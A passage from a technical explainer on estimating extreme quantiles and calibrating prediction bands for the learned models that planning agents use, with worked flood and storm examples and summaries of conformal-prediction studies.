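The scale σ(x) is positive and sets how far exceedances typically go. The shape ξ(x) sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no end, as in the Pareto distribution. If ξ is zero, the bracket becomes an exponential, exp(−(y − u)/σ), and the tail is light but still has no end. If ξ is negative, the bracket reaches zero at a finite value, the upper endpoint u − σ/ξ. Solving the formula for y gives the quantile at any level τ above τ₀:

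q_τ(x) ≈ u(x) + (σ(x)/ξ(x)) · [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ(x) − 1].

Suppose the 95% quantile is 10 and the scale is 2. For the 99.9% quantile, (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ) is 0.05/0.001 = 50. With ξ = 0.2, the 99.9% quantile is 10 + (2/0.2) · (50^0.2 − 1) = 21.9. With ξ = 0, it is 10 + 2 · ln 50 = 17.8, and with ξ = −0.2, it is 15.4.

| Level | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
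| 0.999 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| 0.9999 | 34.7 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| 0.99999 | 54.9 | 27.0 | 18.2 |
| Upper endpoint | infinite | infinite | 20 |

The three tails have the same 95% quantile and almost the same 99% quantile, levels at which data are still fairly plentiful. Their 99.999% quantiles differ by a factor of three. Only the tail with a negative shape parameter has a maximum, and its 99.999% quantile is well below that maximum.

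The fitted tail thus has a maximum only if the estimated shape ξ is negative. The standard large-sample formula gives this estimate a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. A thousand outcomes leave 50 above the 95% quantile, so an estimate of −0.2 has a standard error of about 0.11, and a tail with no maximum remains plausible. The maximum is even less certain than the shape. With u = 10 and σ = 2, it is 15 if ξ is −0.4, 20 if ξ is −0.2 and 50 if ξ is −0.05.

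A lower threshold would give more exceedances and a smaller standard error, but the approximation holds only far out in the tail. For the standard normal distribution, the limiting shape is zero, which corresponds to an exponential tail. An exponential tail fitted above the 95% quantile, with its scale matched to the average excess, gives a 99.999% quantile of 5.2, whereas the true value is 4.3.

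Richards and Huser fitted this distribution to the top 5% of each simulated sample. The resulting quantiles had much less bias at high levels than the ordinary estimates and were usually more accurate, but their uncertainty grew quickly as τ rose. This growth is appropriate, because an estimate that stops at the sample maximum looks stable only because it leaves out the rest of the tail.

The formula also requires a tail that varies smoothly. An event that either happens or doesn't has no such tail, so the method can't infer the possibility of a jammed lock gate or the prize lights in Go-Right from records in which they never occur. The same is true of a flood with a new cause, such as a dam failure, if every recorded flood came from rain.

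### Networks that predict the tail

To make the tail depend on the inputs, Pasche and Engelke train a network to predict its parameters. Their method, the extreme quantile regression network, works in steps:

1. Fit the quantile at a moderate level τ₀ with any standard method, including a network trained on the pinball loss.
2. Keep the training outcomes that lie above it and calculate each one's excess.
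3. Train a second network whose outputs are the scale and shape at each input, by maximizing the probability that the generalised Pareto distribution assigns to those excesses.
4. Put the threshold, scale and shape into the formula to get a quantile at any higher level.

Training is delicate because the likelihood involves both parameters jointly. Pasche and Engelke therefore rewrite it in terms of two parameters whose errors depend less on each other, carefully choose the activation functions, and give the second network the moderate quantile as an extra input.

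They tested a version for time series on the river Aare at Bern, in Switzerland, with data from another river gauge upstream and six rainfall stations. They fitted it to the years 1930–1958 and used it during the flood of August 2005 to forecast, a day ahead, the probability that the flow would exceed its 100-year level, which happens on one day in 36,500 on average. A model trained directly on the pinball loss would be unlikely to estimate that level well, because 29 years of daily records contain only 0.3 exceedances on average.

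On 21 August, the day before the river first passed the 100-year level, the forecast probability of passing it the next day was 920 times the long-run average. Swiss agencies warned too late in 2005, partly because forecasters distrusted the extreme rainfall predictions, so a signal like this could have been useful.

A factor of 920 still gives a probability of only about 2.5%, so the model's 95% quantile for the next day was below the 100-year level. A band between the 5% and 95% quantiles would have missed the flood, while a band reaching up to the 99% quantile would have included it. We can't tell from one flood whether 2.5% was the right probability, but the case shows how much a forecast of tail probabilities can add to a band.

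Other researchers estimate the tail parameters with random forests, boosted trees or statistical models, and Engelke and colleagues review these methods. Many of the methods weight the exceedances by how similar their inputs are to the input of interest. This makes the shortage of data worse, since a thousand records with a 95% threshold give only 50 exceedances across all inputs. Assuming the same tail shape for every input would require much less data, but it would miss inputs where the tail is heavier.

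Errors in the moderate quantile carry over to all the higher ones extrapolated from it. In the linear setting that Bai and colleagues analysed, with ten examples per input, 9.5% of new outcomes exceeded a nominal 95% quantile, instead of 5%. If the tail above that threshold is otherwise correct, 0.19% of outcomes exceed the extrapolated 99.9% quantile, also nearly double the stated 0.1%.

The design can be used with the planning methods' region bounds. Interval arithmetic can bound the threshold, scale and shape outputs over a box of inputs. Because the extrapolated quantile rises with each of them, their upper limits together give a valid upper limit for the quantile. However, a loose upper limit on the shape can make the quantile's limit much too high. In the worked example, using an upper limit of 0.2 when the true shape is 0 raises the 99.9% quantile from 17.8 to 21.9, and the 99.999%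 quantile from 27 to 55.

### Why scores can't pick the right tail

The three candidate tails can be scored on held-out data. Suppose the tail with ξ = 0 is correct, and three forecasts of the 99.9% quantile are 15.4, 17.8 (the correct value) and 21.9. The expected pinball loss is 0.0198 for the correct forecast and about 0.0221 for each of the others. However, the losses vary so much between test cases that it takes about 3,600 independent outcomes to distinguish the correct forecast from the high one, and about 7,000 to distinguish it from the low one.

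Comparing forecasts on a small test set is also biased. If no outcome exceeds 15.4, the forecast of 15.4 has the lowest loss, because each forecast's loss then depends only on how far it lies above the outcomes. With 200 test outcomes this happens about half the time. Choosing a model by its loss at an extreme level therefore tends to favour quantiles that are too low, until a single extreme outcome reverses the ranking.

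Engelke and colleagues also point to tail calibration, a check that Allen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for forecasts of exceedances over a high threshold. In the worked example, 13.5% of the outcomes above 10 should also exceed 14 if ξ is 0, and 7.8% if ξ is −0.2. Telling these shares apart reliably takes about 140 exceedances, or about 2,800 outcomes in total, which is less data than comparing losses at the 99.9% level requires. The check can reject a forecast that puts the wrong share of exceedances between 10 and 14.

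Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem rules out any scoring rule that could determine whether the tail ends at 20, even with unlimited data. With a finite test set, two forecasts can agree up to the largest test outcome and differ only above it, with one ending at 20 and the other having no upper limit. Both then have the same pinball loss and the same count of exceedances at every level whose quantile lies below that outcome.

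## Correcting the bands

Conformal calibration uses outcomes held out from training to measure how often a network's band misses, then widens or narrows the band with a short calculation. This brings average coverage to the nominal level whatever errors the network made, so it can repair the shortfalls caused by overfitting and small samples. It doesn't extend the band to the largest possible outcome, and held-out outcomes can't show where a tail ends. The coverage guarantee also depends on conditions that a planning agent easily breaks.

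### Calibrating a band step by step

Romano and colleagues apply conformal calibration to quantile regression in four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a calibration set, and train the quantile network on the training set only.
2. Give each of the n calibration records a score, the larger of two differences: the low quantile minus the outcome, and the outcome minus the high quantile. If the outcome missed the band, the score is the size of the miss. Inside the band it is negative.
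3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate that the user allows.
4. Use this score as the shift for every future band, by lowering the bottom and raising the top by that amount. A negative shift narrows the band.

Suppose the town wants 80% coverage and sets aside nine evenings. An overfitted network predicts a band of 1.05 to 1.30 metres before a dry day and 2.10 to 3.10 metres before a storm.

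| Evening | Water the next day | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm | 2.50 m | −40 cm |
| Dry | 1.17 m | −12 cm |
| Dry | 1.20 m | −10 cm |
| Dry | 1.26 m | −4 cm |
| Dry | 1.08 m | −3 cm |
| Dry | 1.02 m | 3 cm |
| Dry | 1.35 m | 5 cm |
| **Dry** | **1.38 m** | **8 cm** |
| Storm | 3.35 m | 25 cm |

The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the shift is 8 centimetres. The bands become 0.97 to 1.38 metres on dry days and 2.02 to 3.18 metres on storm days.

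Romano and colleagues prove that the corrected band contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration records and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example, the new evening's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, so it is no higher than the eighth lowest of the original nine with probability 8/10. This argument holds however good or bad the network is.

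This probability averages over calibration sets as well as outcomes. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, give the distribution of coverage for a single calibration set. The standard deviation of coverage is 12 percentage points with nine records and an 80% target, and about 1 point with 1,000 records and a 90% target. The town's corrected bands cover 90.5% of days, within the normal variation for a set of nine records.

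With unlimited calibration evenings, the shift would settle at about 4 centimetres and the overall coverage at 80%. The bands would cover 83% of dry days but only 68% of storm days, up from 62.5% of each, because a single shift adds more coverage where the outcomes are closer together.

### Calibrated networks in experiments

Romano and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90%. The widths in the table are multiples of the average size of the outcome.

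| Method | Coverage | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile network without calibration | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Calibrated quantile network | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Network for the mean, calibrated, same width everywhere | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Network for the mean, calibrated, width varies with the input | 89.95% | 1.81 |

The calibrated quantile bands covered more outcomes and were narrower, although their networks had only half as much training data. Part of the gain came from negative shifts, which narrow bands that are too wide, and part came from tuning the quantile levels used in training, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

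The 90% guarantee applies to the band as a whole, so the 10% of outcomes that may fall outside it could all lie above it. Romano and colleagues therefore also give a version with separate scores for each end, which guarantees that at most 5% of outcomes fall above the band and at most 5% below. Anyone who uses the high quantile in place of a maximum needs this version, although it increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

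Newer methods narrow the bands more than they improve conditional coverage. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) compares several methods on the same networks. On a dataset of protein properties, the bands had an average width of 14.5 with the method of Romano and colleagues and 12.7 with the paper's own method. Both methods had 90% marginal coverage and an estimated conditional coverage of 88%. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) measures coverage in four groups of similar inputs. On one dataset, all five conformal methods covered too few outcomes in the same group.

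Correcting average coverage can make coverage worse in some regions. In the particle-collision tests of *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, the bands were too wide for common collisions, and calibration narrowed them. Because the adjustment was global, it also narrowed the bands in the high-mass tail, where they were already too narrow.

The remedy in that paper is a local correction. The researchers generated 100 new collisions in each of ten mass ranges, calculated the shift each range needed, and interpolated between them. They then subtracted this local shift from the scores and calibrated on 5,000 other collisions, which restores the marginal guarantee. With one gluon, coverage stayed close to the 68% target across the range of masses until the test data became too sparse to measure it. This correction would be harder for the town, which can't produce extra storms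 the way physicists can simulate extra high-mass collisions.

### Correcting for overfitting without holding data back

Records in the calibration set can't help to train the model, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, use every record for both training and calibration. They start from the shortfall in coverage that Bai and colleagues derived for linear models with many inputs. In their simulation with 300 records and 90 inputs, more than 20% of new outcomes exceeded an uncorrected 90% quantile, instead of the intended 10%.

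A fair test of coverage on training data leaves out each record in turn, refits the model, and checks whether the omitted outcome lies below the new prediction. Doing this directly takes n fits for n records, but Gibbs and colleagues found a way to do it with one. Solving a linear quantile regression also produces a number for each record, called its dual variable. This number is τ if the record lies above the fitted surface, −(1 − τ) if it lies below, and somewhere in between if the surface passes through it. Under mild conditions, the dual variable is negative if the record would have fallen below a surface fitted without it, and positive if it would have fallen above. The share of records with negative dual variables is then the leave-one-out coverage.

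They use this to make two corrections and add a third that also relies on dual variables:

- Raise the quantile level used in training until the leave-one-out coverage reaches the target.
- Fix the model's constant at some value, refit the slopes, and adjust the constant until the coverage is right.
- Add the new input to the data with a guessed outcome, refit, and find the highest guess whose dual variable stays below a threshold set by the training records. This takes extra computation for every prediction.

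A model with ten records per input needs a training level of about 94.4% to cover 90% of new outcomes, according to the formula of Bai and colleagues. With many more inputs per record, raising the level is not enough. Even a linear surface that lies on or above every record normally touches d + 1 of them, where d is the number of inputs. Each of these records would lie above the surface if the fit had left it out. About (d + 1)/n of new outcomes therefore exceed the surface, where n is the number of records. With 40 inputs and 200 records, that is about 20%, and no quantile level can lower this share in that model. Gibbs and colleagues also penalize large slopes, so the surface follows individual records less closely.

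They compared the methods with varying numbers of inputs on two real datasets, one with 400 training records on crime and the other with 200 on how often readers shared news articles. All the corrections reached 90% coverage, as did the method of Romano and colleagues, while uncorrected quantile regression fell short as the number of inputs increased. The first two corrections gave the narrowest bands. The third gave wider bands, but whether an outcome fell outside them was least related to the inputs.

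These experiments used only linear models, and the shortcut doesn't extend to a whole neural network because it depends on the mathematics of linear quantile regression. It could correct a network's last layer, which is a linear model, if the earlier layers were trained on separate data.

### Changing the loss

Another approach is to change the training. In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) prove that for any model whose quantiles have exactly the right coverage on a finite dataset, there is another model with a lower pinball loss at every level but worse coverage. The loss rewards both correct coverage and narrow bands, and a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by narrowing the bands. In an artificial example, the loss on test data kept falling while the coverage got worse.

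Chung and colleagues compute their calibration loss over a whole batch of examples. If too few outcomes fall below the predicted quantile, the loss is the total distance of the outcomes above it, divided by the batch size, and can only raise the prediction. If too many fall below, the loss is computed the same way from the outcomes below and can only lower the prediction. It is zero when the share is right. This loss alone would not penalize the crude river model, so they add a penalty on width that applies only when a band covers more than it should. They also fill some batches with similar inputs instead of random ones, so that coverage has to be right within groups. Grouped batches reduced the calibration error of ordinary pinball training on seven of eight datasets.

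They also tested two other methods. One minimizes the interval score, which is the width of the band plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a single band, this score is the sum of the two pinball losses multiplied by 2/α, so it makes a difference only when training on many bands at once, where it gives more weight to those with a small α. The other method calculates the quantiles of the errors of each record's neighbours and fits a model to those quantiles.

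The table averages the calibration errors over eight small standard datasets and over ten measurements of the plasma in a fusion reactor. Researchers use the plasma data to learn models of the reactor and train controllers on those models, so the plasma test is close to planning.

| Training method | Error on small datasets | Error on plasma data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball loss at random levels | 7.3 points | 4.7 points |
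| Interval score | 4.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Calibration loss | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Quantiles of neighbours' errors | 3.8 points | not tested |

The pinball loss gave the narrowest bands for all ten plasma measurements, as the theory would suggest. Chung and colleagues did not use the neighbour method there because close neighbours are rare when there are 468 input variables. The errors are averages over all quantile levels, so they give little information about the tails.

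In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict two bounds, μ₁ and μ₂, rather than particular quantiles. The loss depends on the product κ = (y − μ₁)(y − μ₂), which is negative exactly when the outcome y lies between the bounds. For a target coverage c, the loss is cκ if κ is positive and (c − 1)κ if it is negative. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both bounds are zero, and subtracting one condition from the other shows that the coverage is c.

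The aim is a narrower band for skewed distributions, and Pouplin and colleagues add a penalty that can reward this. Narrowing the band can lower its top, which is the wrong direction for an upper bound. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the band between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 0.05 to 3.0, while the narrowest band with 90% coverage runs from 0 to 2.3, and every outcome it misses lies above it. Without the penalty, the band that minimizes the loss is wider and reaches higher, from about 0.08 to 3.9, because the product κ depends on how far away the large outcomes are.

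### Bands for inputs that are only partly known

Jeary and colleagues combine calibration with region bounds. In their setting, an opponent or a faulty sensor may change each part of the input by up to ε before the network receives it. The outcome still depends on the true input, which lies somewhere in a box B around the one the network receives. They use two methods:

- At prediction time, a verifier bounds the two quantile outputs over the box, and the band runs from L(B) minus the ordinary shift to U(B) plus the ordinary shift.
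- At calibration time, the verifier finds the highest score that each calibration record could have anywhere in its box. The shift comes from these worst-case scores, and each prediction then needs only an ordinary run of the network.

For the first method, if the network had received the true input, the outcome would lie in the ordinary calibrated band with probability at least 1 − α. The true input is in the box, so L(B) is at or below the low quantile predicted for it, and U(B) is at or above the high quantile. The wider band therefore contains the ordinary one and has at least the same coverage. Loose limits, such as those from interval arithmetic, only make the band wider. For the second method, the worst-case scores of the calibration records and the new record are exchangeable, and the score at the changed input can't exceed the new record's worst case, so coverage is again at least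 1 − α.

Jeary and colleagues tested both on three simulated tasks with several agents in two dimensions. The network used the starting state to predict quantiles of the total reward over five steps, and an attack algorithm then altered the inputs. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives coverage for the largest changes (ε = 0.04), with the average width in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary calibration | Verifier at prediction time | Verifier at calibration time |
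| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal while avoiding an opponent | 74.5% (0.49) | 98.5% (0.86) | 96.6% (0.81) |
| Spread out over three landmarks | 76.8% (0.61) | 99.1% (0.99) | 97.7% (1.05) |
| Push an agent away from a landmark | 84.1% (0.65) | 96.1% (0.80) | 92.4% (0.80) |

With ordinary calibration, coverage fell by up to 15 percentage points because the altered inputs no longer resembled the calibration records. The verified bands covered more than necessary and were 22% to 74% wider than the ordinary ones. At ε = 0.01, they were 5% to 26% wider and covered 90.5% to 92.9% of outcomes.

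This justifies a region bound for one true input hidden somewhere in a box. The town could use it when the rain gauge fails on random evenings, since the true rainfall then has the same distribution as in the records. The guarantee would no longer apply if the gauge tended to fail during storms. The result also doesn't justify the stronger claim that the band has 90% coverage at every input in the box.

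The guarantee also weakens with each step a planner simulates, as it does with exact quantiles. It depends on one band covering the whole state and on the planner's states and actions resembling those in the calibration records.

### Very small miss rates

With n calibration records, the ordinary method returns an infinite band if α is below 1/(n + 1), because the position in step 3 is beyond the last score. A miss rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 records, and with exactly 999 the largest score sets the shift. A four-step simulation of Go-Right has 52 bands, and a joint guarantee of 90% needs a miss rate of about 0.19% for each band, which would require at least 519 records per model.

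Pasche and colleagues get a finite upper bound by extrapolating the scores. They use a model designed for extreme quantiles and score each calibration record by the outcome minus the predicted quantile. They then fit a generalised Pareto tail to the highest 5% of the scores. Estimating the shift directly from this tail tends to give too low a value, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the shift.

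The upper confidence limit for a quantile of the scores can itself fall below the true quantile, so the allowed miss rate has to include that error. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the band can use a 99.95% upper confidence limit for the 99.95% quantile. The limit is at or above the true quantile with probability at least 99.95%, and the new score is at or below that quantile with probability 99.95%. The two events are independent, so both happen, and the limit covers the new score, at least 99.9% of the time.

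In simulations with ten inputs, the calibration sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 records and the allowed miss rates were between 0.1% and 0.001%. The ordinary method usually returned infinite bounds. Direct estimates from the tail fell short of the target, especially with few records. The upper confidence limits mostly reached it, even, on average, when the original model was a poor linear one. Their most cautious version fell slightly short in only one case with a neural network, at the smallest miss rate. With light-tailed noise, the bounds were higher than necessary. The calculation was also sometimes unstable, with numerical problems in 85% of runs in the hardest case, which had 1,000 records. The researchers recommend a resampling method as a fallback.

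They also applied the method to the river Aare at Bern, forecasting the flow one day ahead. They trained on data up to 1951, calibrated on ten years and tested on the following 38. Because the errors are larger in some seasons, they gave more weight to calibration days from a similar time of year to the forecast date. The uncorrected models mostly had too many exceedances. Ordinary calibration worked at moderate levels but made coverage worse at somewhat higher ones, and gave infinite bounds at the two highest. The extrapolated bounds stayed finite and met the target at every level, up to 99.99%.

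At that top level, a correct bound would be exceeded only 1.4 times in 38 years on average. The test is weak at that level because, if the days are independent, a bound that was exceeded twice as often as it should be would still be exceeded at most once about 23% of the time. Pasche and colleagues also ended the test period in 1999 because the river's behaviour changed considerably afterwards, so the test leaves out the flood of August 2005.

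Extrapolation gives up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary calibration, since it depends on the shape of the tail.

### One average, one outcome, one distribution

Calibration guarantees only marginal coverage, an average over all cases, so it can leave a rare event outside the band. If a network can't distinguish the icy evenings when the lock gate may jam, calibration to 90% leaves its band at zero width. Calibrating the upper end to 99.5% raises it by 1 on every evening, icy or not. The usual remedy is to calibrate separately in groups, such as icy evenings, which gives each group its own guarantee. But this requires knowing which groups matter and having enough records for each.

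A common shift also doesn't help a planner that only ranks situations by the width of a single band, because it adds the same amount to every width and leaves the order unchanged.

The guarantee covers one outcome at a time. For example, *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* calibrates each component of the stress in a material separately, which gives only a weak guarantee for all of them together. To get a joint guarantee, you can scale the scores to a common unit and calibrate on the largest one in each case. The bands then have to be wide enough for the worst component. The same method works for a sequence of steps if the calibration set contains whole sequences.

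New data must resemble the calibration data, and this condition is the hardest for a planner to meet because an agent's states and actions change as it learns. If the change is known and affects only how often each input occurs, weighting the calibration data can correct for it. For example, if storms double from 20% to 40% of days, each storm evening in the calibration set gets a weight of 2 and each dry evening 0.75. The town's fixed 95% bound then rises from 3.00 to 3.20 metres, which is correct for the new mixture.

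An agent can rarely calculate these weights exactly. It can calculate how much more often it now takes an action in a given state, but it can't easily calculate how much more often it reaches that state. Weighting also can't make up for states that are missing from the calibration set. If the new input's weight is more than a fraction α of the total weight, the weighted method returns an infinite band. This warning is correct, but a planner that received one at every unfamiliar state would never use its model in those states.

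Online methods don't need to know how the data change. They adjust the miss rate a that the band aims for after each outcome, according to

a_new = a_old + η · (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Each miss makes the next band wider, and each hit makes it slightly narrower. Over T outcomes, the average miss rate differs from α by the total change in a, divided by ηT. Since a stays close to the range from 0 to 1, this difference shrinks as T grows, however the data behave. For α = 0.1 and η = 0.02, it is at most 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.5 after 10,000. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* proves a long-run result of this kind for each forecast horizon.

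A band with the right average coverage can still miss on the steps that matter. In Go-Right, a randomly moving agent wins on 1.5% of steps, so a band could miss every win and still keep its 90% coverage. Online calibration also needs an actual outcome to compare with each band. The agent gets one for every real step but never for the simulated steps, whose reliability it needs to judge.
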